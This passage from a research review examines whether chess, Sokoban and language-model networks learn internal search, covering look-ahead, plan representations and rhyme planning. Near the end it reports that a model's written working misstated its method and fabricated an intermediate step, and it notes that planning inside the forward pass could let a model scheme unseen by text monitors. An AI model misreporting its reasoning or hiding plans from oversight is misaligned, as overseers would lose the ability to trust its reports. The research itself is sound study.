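Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to the same network on puzzles with longer solutions. He reports that the network processes information up to the seventh move, which is the player's fourth, though the evidence is weaker for later moves. Patching the fifth move's square had a noticeable effect in most groups of puzzles. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect, and a probe for that move did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network. Cruz places the seventh move near the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

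A later move's effect depended heavily on the kind of position. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The fifth move had a strong effect when the fourth move, played by the opponent, captured on the square where the third had landed, and almost none when the fifth captured on the square where the fourth had landed. The same contrast appeared for the third move, and to some extent for the seventh. Cruz takes this to mean that Leela has learned something general about such sequences that it can apply at different distances.

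The heads involved also varied. L12H12 was most important after a sacrifice on the first move, especially when the line ended in checkmate. Another head, L12H17, mattered more in some longer lines without a checkmate. In three-move puzzles where the first two moves landed on different squares, no single head stood out.

A hand-written tree search applies the same procedure to every position, so this unevenness is a reason to doubt that Leela has learned tree search. It could instead have several specialized mechanisms for following common kinds of sequences. Cruz says he can't determine whether the behavior is "true planning or sophisticated pattern matching".

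### Are several lines compared?

Jenner and his co-authors did not test whether Leela compares lines of play, and they use the word "search" only for networks that do so. Cruz began to test this. From about 4 million Lichess puzzles, he selected about 600 in which Leela gave two first moves a probability of at least 30 percent each and predicted a definite continuation after each. He then patched the squares of one line and measured the effect on the other.

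Patching the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line. Cruz concludes that the network considers alternative sequences. The effects were fairly small, and the results he plots come from four groups of 36 to 111 puzzles each.

Weakening one line would make the other line's first move more likely whether or not the network compares them. The policy's probabilities have to add up to 1, so lowering the score of any move raises the probability of all the others. Suppose two first moves each have a probability of 45 percent. If damage to the second line lowers the score of its first move by 1, the probability of the other move rises to 63 percent. Cruz's experiment therefore supports the claim that Leela represents parts of two lines, and that each affects the score of its own first move. Showing that Leela compares the lines by value would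 require finding an estimate of how well each line turns out, changing one of the estimates and checking whether the choice changes to match.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that the calculations for different moves are largely separate in BT4, a newer Leela network. The researchers approximated BT4's layers with components that are easier to interpret, such as one that responds to the squares an enemy rook defends. They then listed the 100 components with the most influence on each of the network's two highest-rated moves. On average, 7 percent of the components on either list appeared on both. The figure was 14 percent when both moves started from the same square, and under 2 percent when the network rated one move much higher than the other.

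Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning. It is consistent with the network computing support for each candidate move separately and the output layer picking the move with the most. If so, Leela passes the test for several candidates more convincingly than the clock-addition circuit does, because it computes something specific to each move. But a final ranking of scores is no better evidence of search in Leela than in that circuit.

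Their main example also shows how unreliable the result can be. A search one move deep would find White's immediate checkmate with the queen, but BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8 percent and gives a pawn capture a slightly higher one. When the researchers switched off a component that detects White's pawn on g2, which seems to have nothing to do with the checkmate, the probability of the right move rose to 90.6 percent.

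### Finding the right move and playing another

Leela can also find a winning line and not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same type of network as Jenner et al. They determined which move the network would choose after each layer by disabling the contributions of all later layers. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first in some intermediate layer but not in the final output.

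They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated the earlier tests. The results were similar but somewhat weaker. A probe found the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles. Zeroing the same single number in L12H12 again lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles. So the representation of the winning line still raised the probability of its first move, but other influences outweighed it.

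Those influences seem to be a preference for safe play. Most of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, and in 68 percent of cases Leela chose a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations near the end of the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of puzzles, the same kind of adjustment raised the solve rate from 88.6 to 92.4 percent, although it also made some correct answers wrong.

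When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it spent an average of 93 percent of its visits on the right move, so the training target did not cause the mistakes. They think that caution usually helped in training and carried over to rare positions where it doesn't.

The forgotten puzzles also provide evidence about whether Leela's policy compares lines of play. Sandmann and his co-authors ran Leela's value output on the position after the right move and on the position after the move Leela had chosen. It rated the position after the right move higher in 97 percent of the puzzles. The policy doesn't have these ratings when it chooses a move, because computing them takes extra forward passes. But if it had compared the two lines using internal estimates of similar quality, it should have chosen differently. In these positions, at least, it seems to choose in some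 other way.

### The 2019 conjecture

The chess results fit part of the conjecture. A network that plays well in a single pass does look ahead in some difficult positions, and this helps it find the right move. Its look-ahead is still far from a tree search, and adding one makes it play much better. In a tournament run by Ruoss and his co-authors, a Leela network had an Elo rating of 2292 using its policy alone and 2858 with a search of 400 simulations per move. With that gap, the version with search should take about 96 percent of the points in games between the two.

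Finding look-ahead in one family of networks can't establish the conjecture that a network would plausibly *have to* learn something like search. A network that played equally well without representing later moves would be evidence against it. Nobody has checked whether the network of Ruoss and his co-authors looks ahead, but Jenner and his co-authors consider it possible because it is similar in design and strength to the one they studied.

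All of these networks also learned from the results of a search, so their look-ahead might come from imitating it. *Beyond Search-Imitation* describes improving a network by reinforcement learning on games it plays without search. If a network learned chess this way from the beginning and still represented later moves, that would be better evidence that strong play itself favors look-ahead.

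## A Sokoban network that builds and revises plans

A network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban learned to plan from reward alone, whereas the chess networks had search results to imitate. Researchers have read the Sokoban network's plans from its activations, changed those plans, and traced in its weights how it builds them.

In Sokoban, a player moves around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond is free. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one push can make a level unsolvable. The training levels have four boxes and four targets on an 8×8 floor surrounded by walls.

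### Training without a teacher

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network's design, called DRC. Most later work examines the DRC(3,3) version, which has three recurrent layers and runs each of them three times before every move. Each layer has 32 *channels*, which are grids with one number for each square of the board. A layer updates a square mainly from the 3×3 block of squares around it, using the same weights everywhere. The numbers carry over from one move to the next, so the network can continue an unfinished computation. A copy trained at FAR AI has 1.29 million weights.

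The network learned those weights through reinforcement learning. In FAR AI's training setup, the agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. Its designers gave it no solutions, no description of the rules, and no built-in search procedure.

The DRC agent from Guez et al. solved 99 percent of new levels from the same source as its training levels. An earlier design with a built-in mechanism for simulating future moves solved 84 percent. With seven boxes instead of four, the DRC agent's performance fell by only 3.5 percent. The experimenters also forced trained agents to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of harder levels. This delay gave the agents only extra time to compute, yet their results improved by about 5 percent.

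Guez and his co-authors call this a "behaviourist approach", which detects planning by its effects. These effects suggest planning but don't show what the network computes. Dead-end filling also works on larger problems and improves with more steps, and a large network with no memory between moves solved 96 percent of the same Sokoban levels.

### A plan without a search

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes having a plan from searching, a distinction the behavioral tests do not make. A *plan* is a sequence of future actions. A network *causally represents* a plan if a simple probe can read the plan from its activations and changing those activations changes the actions to match. A *search* generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value.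 A network that developed a single plan and corrected it along the way would have a plan but would not search.

Researchers found good evidence that the network forms a plan. One probe predicts, for each square, the direction in which a box will next move from it. It correctly predicted over 90 percent of box moves 50 steps ahead. The researchers then altered the activations so that the probe would predict a different direction. The box moved in the new direction in 49 percent of cases, and in 82.5 percent at least one of the three alternative directions worked. The same intervention with a similar probe for the agent's own steps worked much less often (7 and 21 percent), which suggests that the network plans mainly in terms of boxes.

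The plan gets longer and more accurate while the agent stands still. Six idle steps raised the success rate by 4.7 percent, but with more than 16 it fell slightly. Without the extra time, the agent failed some levels that it could solve with it. In those failures, it put its first box on a target about four steps too early. In one such level, it pushed a box onto a target in a way that blocked the next box's path.

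The agent also gains time without anyone forcing it to wait. It sometimes walks in a loop, touching no box, and returns to where it started, although each step costs 0.1 points. Most of these loops begin in the first five steps of a level. Taufeeque and colleagues give several reasons to think that their function is to allow more computation:

- At the start of a loop, the plan is worse than at comparable moments elsewhere, and it improves about 60 percent faster during the loop.
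- Six forced idle steps eliminate about 75 percent of the early loops.
- When the researchers trained versions that could stand still at a lower cost than moving, the agents replaced many of the looping steps with standing still, while the total time spent on both stayed about the same.

The evidence for search was much weaker. The probe sometimes showed the network dropping one route for another, but the researchers never found two plans present at the same time or a mechanism for choosing between them. To look for a number that might represent each plan's value, they trained probes on the output of the critic, which estimates future reward. The probes could read the overall estimate almost perfectly, but the researchers saw no pattern on individual squares that matched the values of different plans. The number of idle steps a level needed was also only weakly related to the amount of work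 it required from A\*, a standard search algorithm. The researchers concluded, with "low confidence", that the network does not search, but allowed that it might search in a way they had not recognized.

### Reading the network as a search from both ends

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own DRC(3,3) agent and came to the opposite view. They define an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. Each of their probes has only 160 weights and reads the activations at a single square. By drawing an arrow on each square where the probe predicts a push, they could map the whole plan and follow it from one round of computation to the next.

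On these maps, routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often for several boxes at once. Bush and his co-authors compare this to "parallelized bidirectional search". The maps also changed when a route was impossible. In one level, the first plan routed a box down a short corridor, where the box would have kept the agent from reaching the side it had to push from next. A few rounds later, the map showed a longer route that worked. In another level, the plan first routed two boxes to the same target, then rerouted the one that could go to a different target.

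Bush and his co-authors take these revisions as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, but they call the evidence qualitative. The maps show that a better route replaces a bad one, but they don't show what removed the bad one. A rule that erased impossible pushes one at a time might produce the same maps.

Their interventions are stronger evidence that the plan controls behavior. In 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, they changed the activations to favor the long one. When they changed the last layer, the agent took the long route and solved the level 98.8 percent of the time, compared with 27.8 percent for random changes of similar size. For box-pushing routes, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 percent. In some levels that the agent could solve only with extra thinking time, inserting one correct step of the plan had the same effect as the extra time.

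### Channels that store moves

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then looked for the mechanism in the weights of the FAR AI network. They found that probes were unnecessary because individual channels already hold the plan. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right.

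They classify 59 of the network's 96 channels as *path channels*. Twenty of these store box moves, ten store the agent's moves, and the rest combine several directions. Some path channels are short-term, covering roughly the next ten moves, and others are long-term, covering moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel can hold the second push until the first has happened. The other 37 channels mostly mark targets, relay the next move or have no clear meaning.

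To test this classification, the researchers erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps, but let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing the path channels lowered the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6 percent, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also erased 37 path channels chosen at random, which lowered the solve rate by 41.3 percent. So the path channels hold most, but not all, of the information the network needs to keep between moves.

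The researchers also edited channels to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take, and counted how often this worked:

| What the researchers edited | Success (percent) |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next move over the whole board | 99.7 |
| Channels that pick out the next move at the agent's square | 98.9 |
| Box and agent path channels | 88.1 |
| Box path channels only | 86.3 |
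| Agent path channels only | 53.2 |
| Activations, using the earlier box probe | 82.5 |
| Activations, using the earlier agent probe | 20.7 |

The agent path channels do worse because they affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included both situations. The first two rows cover parts of the network close to the output, so their high scores are weak evidence of planning. Comparing the path channels with the probes is more informative. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the probes had also picked up channels that merely correlate with the plan.

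### How a plan grows

A *kernel* is a small grid of weights through which one channel affects another, or itself, at nearby squares. By inspecting the kernels, the researchers could describe how a plan arises:

1. Kernels that read the board activate path channels at the boxes and next to the targets.
2. Extension kernels lengthen these beginnings one square at a time, forward from a box and backward from a target. Some continue in a straight line and others turn a corner. The straight ones have larger weights, so a path tends to turn only when it can't go on.
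3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop a path. The extension kernels also carry these negative values back along it and so erase its last few squares.
4. Where short-term channels for different directions are active on the same square, they suppress each other, and the strongest wins.

The extension kernels contain some knowledge of the game, because they encode where a push moves a box. Here is a simplified picture of the second step, with a box B, a target T and an arrow for each planned push to the right:

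```
board            B  .  .  .  .  .  T
start            >  .  .  .  .  >  T
after 1 round    >  >  .  .  >  >  T
after 2 rounds   >  >  >  >  >  >  T
```

The two ends meet after two rounds. A path that grew only from the box would need five.

One test level shows how this pruning works. The path growing backward from the target went straight through a junction, turned and ran into a wall. Negative values then spread back from the wall and weakened the path at the junction. The other branch took over there and met the path from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the original path remained and the finished plan went through the wall. They repeated this intervention on cases, drawn from 512 levels, where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. It prevented the weakening 85 percent of the time in long-term channels and 49 percent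 in short-term ones, where negative values also have other functions.

To test how paths compete, the researchers built a level in which a box could go down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes were active at first, but the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

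The researchers also used this understanding to repair a failure. The network can't handle boards of other sizes by itself, because its final part accepts only the training size, but a probe can replace that part and read the next move from the last layer. Even then, the network failed on a 40×40 version of the level with the junction, which has 16 times the area of its training boards. The path values faded with distance, and the plan never got far enough. Strengthening the weights that maintain and extend the plan fixed this without retraining. (The paper's main text gives a factor of 1.4, but the appendix gives 1.2 and shows that with 1.4 the plan gets stuck in a loop.) The repair is good evidence for the account because it follows from a specific diagnosis of the failure.

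Four other networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed path channels and similar kernels. In the main network, the pattern of mutual suppression was present after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps.

The researchers can't explain how the agent decides when to switch between boxes. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first. A small change to an obstacle can also change the plan for no apparent reason. The account explains how the network finds routes better than how it coordinates them, and this gap is important because the order of pushes often determines whether a Sokoban level can be solved.

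### Does the network compare plans?

The 2025 paper claims much more than the 2024 one, although Taufeeque is the first author of both. It says its results answer "in the affirmative" the question of whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. "Agentic" here means that the Sokoban network chooses actions that change its surroundings, unlike transformers that fit a regression.

The new evidence changes the result of the first of the four tests. On the level with two equal routes, two candidate routes for the same box are active at the same time, which the earlier study had not found. They are overlapping marks on one map rather than entries in a list, but the network constructs them for each level, unlike the 113 hours on the clock. The network also passes the test for more computation, though iteration alone is not search.

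It is harder to judge whether the network passes the test for scoring. Taufeeque and colleagues think that path values act somewhat like a value function, a measure of how good it is to take a given action in a given situation. Targets contribute positive values and obstacles negative ones, and both spread along the path. Where paths conflict, the higher value wins. If this is right, it could explain why the 2024 search for plan values failed. Those probes looked for the critic's estimate of future reward, whereas here the strength of a path would itself be the score, with no separate part of the network doing the scoring.

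There are good reasons to doubt this reading. The network compares the strengths of different directions on one square, not the outcomes of whole plans. Path strength also doesn't track the number of steps, which affects the training reward. The researchers showed this by starting the network with two nearly finished routes in its activations, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing two squares. The network chose the longer route because that path reached the target with a higher value. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter one. So the network favors whichever route connects first and most strongly. It normally chooses the shorter route only because paths grow at a limited speed.

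However, a network that favors the first route to connect could still be searching. Breadth-first search also finds the shortest route because that route connects first. A version that records only which square each step came from never measures a route's length, yet it would be strange to say that it doesn't search. It doesn't need to score routes because it explores shorter ones first.

Like dead-end filling, the Sokoban network erases paths that lead nowhere. If it did only that, there would be little reason to call its procedure a search. But dead-end filling leaves every route around a loop marked, while the network also has a mechanism that picks one of two workable routes. Disabling this mechanism leaves both routes in place.

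Pruning and competition therefore count as scoring if a score can be any signal that depends on where a path leads and determines whether the path survives, but not if a score must estimate how good the outcome would be. The 2024 definition of search requires an evaluation of "predicted outcomes" but also allows heuristics and partial plans, so it doesn't clearly rule out either reading. The case that the network searches is reasonably good for the route of a single box but weaker for the whole plan, since nobody has shown that it compares different orders of moving the boxes.

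### Where the objective is

If the network is a mesa-optimizer, it should have a mesa-objective, and the obvious candidate is getting the boxes onto the targets. The board shows where the targets are, and moving them changes the plan, just as moving the endpoints changes a maze network's answer. The weights encode that boxes belong on targets, chiefly in the kernels that start a backward path at every target. As with the regression transformers, training fixed the objective, and the input only supplies a new problem.

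The interventions changed this network's plans without changing that objective. In the 2024 study, when the researchers stopped steering the agent along a poor route, it usually worked out and followed a better one. This resembles the recovery from disturbance in Flint's definition of an optimizing system, and suggests that something more stable than the current plan determines where the boxes should go.

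Replacing the objective would require a different kind of edit. One could try to alter the kernels that respond to targets so that they respond to another feature of the board, such as corners. If the rest of the network then planned routes to corners, it would pass the third test, but only for objectives of the form "push boxes to squares of this kind". The preference for short routes would be harder to replace because it results from the speed at which paths grow and isn't stored in any one part of the network. In a planner with a table of distances, one could replace the distances with tolls, but this network has no such table.

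The critic assigns a number to each situation, but that number may not reveal the network's objective. Taufeeque and colleagues think the critic probably counts the active squares in the path channels. If so, it measures the length of a plan the network has already made and does not help choose the plan. In CoinRun, too, the critic's estimates were a poor guide to what the agent was heading for.

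The researchers describe the difference between the path values and the training reward as benign, but it shows how such differences arise. The reward penalized every step, and the network learned a procedure that usually saves steps without representing the penalty. On ordinary boards, following the path values and maximizing the reward lead to nearly the same behavior, so training put little pressure on the network to correct the difference.

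### A narrow task that rewards planning

Hubinger and colleagues suggested that keeping tasks narrow might make mesa-optimizers less likely. Sokoban is very narrow, with fixed rules, four possible moves and boards of a single size, yet training on it still produced a network that plans. The 900,000 training levels are all the same kind of puzzle, but they require different moves, so a stored list of moves for one level is useless in the next. In the 2019 toy model, this sort of variety favors search.

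The network's narrowness did limit what it plans for. Its path channels can represent pushes and steps on a grid, and these studies give no evidence that it plans for anything else. In this respect it resembles Drexler's efficient path planner.

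## Arithmetic and planning ahead in language models

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text of every kind, and it acquires many abilities in the process, whereas the Sokoban network learned one kind of puzzle. Researchers have looked inside language models to study how they add two numbers and how they end a line of verse with a rhyme. The models appear to add by fixed computation. Some also prepare a rhyme ahead of time, but the evidence that they compare possible rhymes is weak. Search is much easier to find in the reasoning that many newer models write out before they answer.

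### Adding with circles and rules of thumb

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the clock procedure in three open language models with six to eight billion weights. Of the 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J answered 80.5 percent correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent and Llama3.1-8B 98.0 percent.

In all three, the activations for a number approximately follow a *helix*. One part grows steadily with the number, while other parts go around circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. The small clock networks used different frequencies depending on their random starting weights, but the helix's periods suit decimal notation. For example, the circle of period 10 tracks the last digit. The steady part distinguishes 95 from 195, which have the same position on all four circles.

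Describing a position on this helix takes nine numbers. To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on one sum and patched in the activations for a number from another. At the most sensitive layer, this raised the score of the other sum's answer by 8.34. Patching in only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, and patching in a general-purpose summary of the activations, also nine numbers long, raised it by 6.13.

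Attention in GPT-J copies the helices for the two numbers being added to the equals sign. Neurons in the middle layers then build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn that into scores for the possible answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the neurons combine the two helices. This gap matters because the Clock and Pizza algorithms use the same circles and differ only in how they combine them. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the Clock could be one of several methods working together.

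Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had reached a different conclusion by examining single neurons in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama3 models. When Llama3-8B computes 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when a number falls within a certain range. No single neuron picks out 158, but together they give it the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

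About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5 percent, were enough for the model to get most answers right, and 91 percent of those neurons fit one of the patterns the researchers had defined. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy from about 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the pattern applied, and by less on other problems. When the model got a problem wrong, it had patterns that applied, but they gave the right answer too little support.

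They also followed Pythia-6.9B through its training and saw nothing like grokking. The rules accumulated gradually, and the model already depended on them at the earliest stage when it was good at arithmetic. However, the researchers picked the patterns by eye and counted a neuron as matching a pattern if the overlap exceeded 60 percent, so the categories partly reflect their choices.

In a third account, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Single neurons often have several unrelated functions, so the researchers trained a substitute for them. It consists of 30 million *features*, many of which each respond to one recognizable thing. The researchers then traced how the features affect one another and tested the results by intervening on Haiku itself.

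To add 36 and 59, Haiku follows two paths at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other looks up the last digits, 6 and 9, in a stored table of one-digit sums and finds that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. Haiku also uses this table entry in text that contains no written sum. In a list of references, it had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960. When the researchers replaced the "6 and 9" feature with one for "9 and 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

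These accounts overlap. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a circle of period 2, and one that responds to sums ending in 5 follows a circle of period 10. In both accounts, the model produces the answer by combining several partial descriptions of it. They differ on whether the neurons carry out one procedure, which first represents the sum and then reads it out, or many separate rules. Finding a helix for the sum does not rule out separate rules, because a large enough set of rules about ranges and last digits might produce something that looks like a helix.

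None of this is search, except in the loose sense that any network that ranks its outputs is searching. Researchers have not seen any part of these models propose 95 as the answer to 36 + 59 and then check it. For arithmetic, at least, training on varied text seems to have produced a bag of heuristics close to the collection of situational habits that John Wentworth thought compactness would probably rule out.

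### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Haiku wrote the first word of the new line. The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise, writing a sensible line word by word and choosing a rhyming word only at the end.

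Several interventions showed that these features matter:

- When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku tended to end the line with "habit" and wrote a different middle to suit it.
- When they suppressed both words and added a feature for "green", "green" became a likely ending. The change worked only at the line break and had no effect at other tokens.
- In 25 randomly chosen poems, they added "rabbit" or "green", and Haiku ended the line with the added word in 70 percent of cases.

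The word Haiku plans also influences the words that lead up to it. In the original couplet, the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which made "like" more probable. The Sokoban network similarly represents a future push and moves toward it.

The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model, Haiku, may not always plan, or their features may miss some of its plans. They report that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their case studies are among these successes.

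### Does Haiku compare "rabbit" with "habit"?

Lindsey and colleagues describe Haiku as "considering multiple alternatives". Two candidate words specific to this poem are active at once, but a stored association between a sound and the words that contain it would also activate both. The experiments do not identify any estimate in the model of how good a line each word would lead to.

The switch to "habit" doesn't show that the model compared possible endings either. As in the chess experiments on two lines of play, weakening one option favors the other whether or not the model compared them. Nobody has yet found and altered a signal in the model that represents how well each ending suits the poem.

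The added words also suggest that Haiku does little checking after it chooses a rhyme word. With "green" added, Haiku followed a line ending in "light" with "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The new line makes sense and leads naturally to its last word, but it doesn't rhyme. No later step replaced the word, although the intervention may have been strong enough to override such a step. The Sokoban network, by contrast, usually found a good route again after researchers stopped steering it.

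### Planning in other models

Outsiders can't repeat the Haiku experiments because they don't have access to the model's weights. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *What's the Plan?* and add that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples. Later studies therefore use open models, with mixed results.

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion weights. It answered, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so this model seems to have improvised. It did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which is numbered 1 in the program. Features for that "1" were already influencing the model when it wrote an earlier comma. When the researchers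 suppressed them, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. A representation of a future word must cause the model to produce that word, and to write a context that fits it. Both conditions can hold over a very short distance. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant". In the Qwen-3 family, the smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that required it. Suppressing the "accountant" features made "an" less likely, and strengthening them corrected many of the models' errors.

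The larger Qwen-3 models rhymed couplets more than half the time. They often identified a rhyme early but rarely used it to shape the rest of the line.

Maar and colleagues are more confident, and call implicit planning "a universal mechanism" present from one billion weights upward. They tested 23 models by *steering*. They averaged a model's activations at the end of many first lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added the difference to the activations for a new first line. When they did this at the line's last word, most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed.

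That result doesn't by itself show planning, because a model that improvised would also look back at the first line when it needed a rhyme, find the altered word and rhyme with that. To avoid this problem, they ran another test in which they deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the second line did lead toward its rhyme. But it might start to do so only shortly before the end. In Gemma2 9B, the two attention heads that carried most of the steering effect made a difference mainly late in the line.

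Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether models use the information they represent about a coming rhyme. A probe at the line break could predict the rhyme word in large models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, and did better on larger models within each family. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme in up to 63 percent of samples, although they used only five pairs of prompts and the rate varied a lot between pairs. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

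Size alone doesn't explain which models use the line break, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma one. Even in Gemma, the patching changed which sound the line ended with but, unlike the Haiku interventions, doesn't show that the model had selected a particular word. All the models in these studies are also much less capable than the strongest models of 2026, so the findings may not apply to those models.

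### Search in one pass and search on the page

An early, informal experiment tested whether GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo could search without writing out their working. Each entry in a list had a value that took one step to work out, and the model had to name the entry with the highest value. Both models did best when they wrote out their working. GPT-4-turbo had some success without doing so when the instructions came before the list, perhaps because it could work out each value as it read the entry. Neither model could do the task without written working when the instructions came after the list. The studies of Haiku and the open models have since found representations of future words inside single forward passes, including several candidates at once in Haiku. They have not found a step where the model scores the candidates and picks the best, which the list task also required.

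The design of a transformer makes it difficult to evaluate several candidates at once. Each layer runs only once per token, so evaluating ten candidates at a single token would take roughly ten copies of the evaluating circuit. The Sokoban network avoids this problem by using the same weights on every square and in every round. A language model can reuse its weights by writing, because each new token takes another forward pass, which can draw on everything the model has written so far.

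Maar and colleagues quote a related objection, that a system which takes constant time per token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". They reply that simple planning, such as preparing a rhyme, doesn't need much computation. The objection is also weaker for models that can write out intermediate results, since they can spend more tokens on harder problems.

*Reasoning models* are language models trained to write out a long stretch of working before they answer. Suppose that a prompt asks for 24, using each of the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8 once. The working might contain these attempts, invented here for illustration:

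| Attempt | Result | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 7 + 8 + 8 | 27 | too high |
| 4 × 8 − 8 | 24 | right total, but the 7 is left over |
| (8 − 4) × 7 − 8 | 20 | too low |
| (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4 | 24 | correct |

This meets the four tests for search much more plainly than anything in the rhyme studies. The model constructs candidates for this problem and writes them out. It checks each one in a step separate from the attempt, and a failed check leads to another attempt. More computation helps, because a model forced to stop after the third attempt would have no answer.

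The objective is also easy to change through the prompt. If the goal is instead the largest possible result, the answer for the same numbers becomes 4 × 7 × 8 × 8 = 1,792, and the attempt that was correct before is now a poor one. A regression transformer's input can change the problem but not the standard for a good answer. In a reasoning model, the weights supply general methods for proposing and checking answers, and the prompt can specify what to check for. The search procedure is also learned, unlike the hand-written tree search in Go programs.

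Each step of a written search may still come from a fixed computation. The model could work out 4 × 8 with a bag of heuristics and produce the next attempt from a learned pattern. The search happens through repeated writing and rereading, so no single forward pass has to perform it.

The written working can also misrepresent how a model reached its answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, its reply described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but it had used the same rough estimate and table of last digits as before. In another case, Haiku's text looked like a calculation, but the model had started from a target answer and worked backward, making up an intermediate value that would lead there.

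A model can appear in its written text to pursue the objective stated in the prompt while its answer depends on something else. This is easier to test when the model writes out its search, because researchers can alter an attempt or a check in the text and see whether the final answer changes. Planning inside the forward pass produces no text to read or edit, so Hanna and Ameisen warn that it could allow a model to scheme without alerting anyone who monitors its text.

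## Is there a line between a fixed algorithm and an internal search?

None of the networks in the seven cases clearly passes all four tests for search. The table covers the best-understood network or family of networks in each case. For language models, it covers only what happens within a single forward pass. "Unknown" means the evidence is missing.

| Case | Several candidates? | Separable scoring? | Exchangeable objective? | Better with more computation? |
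|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | weakly: the same 113 hours for every sum | partly: ranks the hours against a finished sum | only by adding a constant | no |
| CoinRun agent | unknown | unknown: the critic doesn't explain the moves | unknown | no: one pass per image |
| Mazes without loops | no: one map of the maze | no | no | yes |
| Regression | one estimate at a time | no: errors go straight into the update | no: always squared error | yes: more layers help |
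| Chess | yes: parts of two lines | unknown | unknown | no: one pass per position |
| Sokoban | yes: two routes for one box | disputed: path strength may be the score | unknown | yes, up to a point |
| Language models | yes: two rhyme words at once | unknown | unknown | no: one pass per token |

These networks can't be put in a single order from least to most search-like, because the order depends on the test. The maze network does well only on the test of using more computation. Leela represents parts of several lines of play, but it runs once per position and can't take longer. It therefore ranks above the maze network on representing candidates but below it on using more computation.

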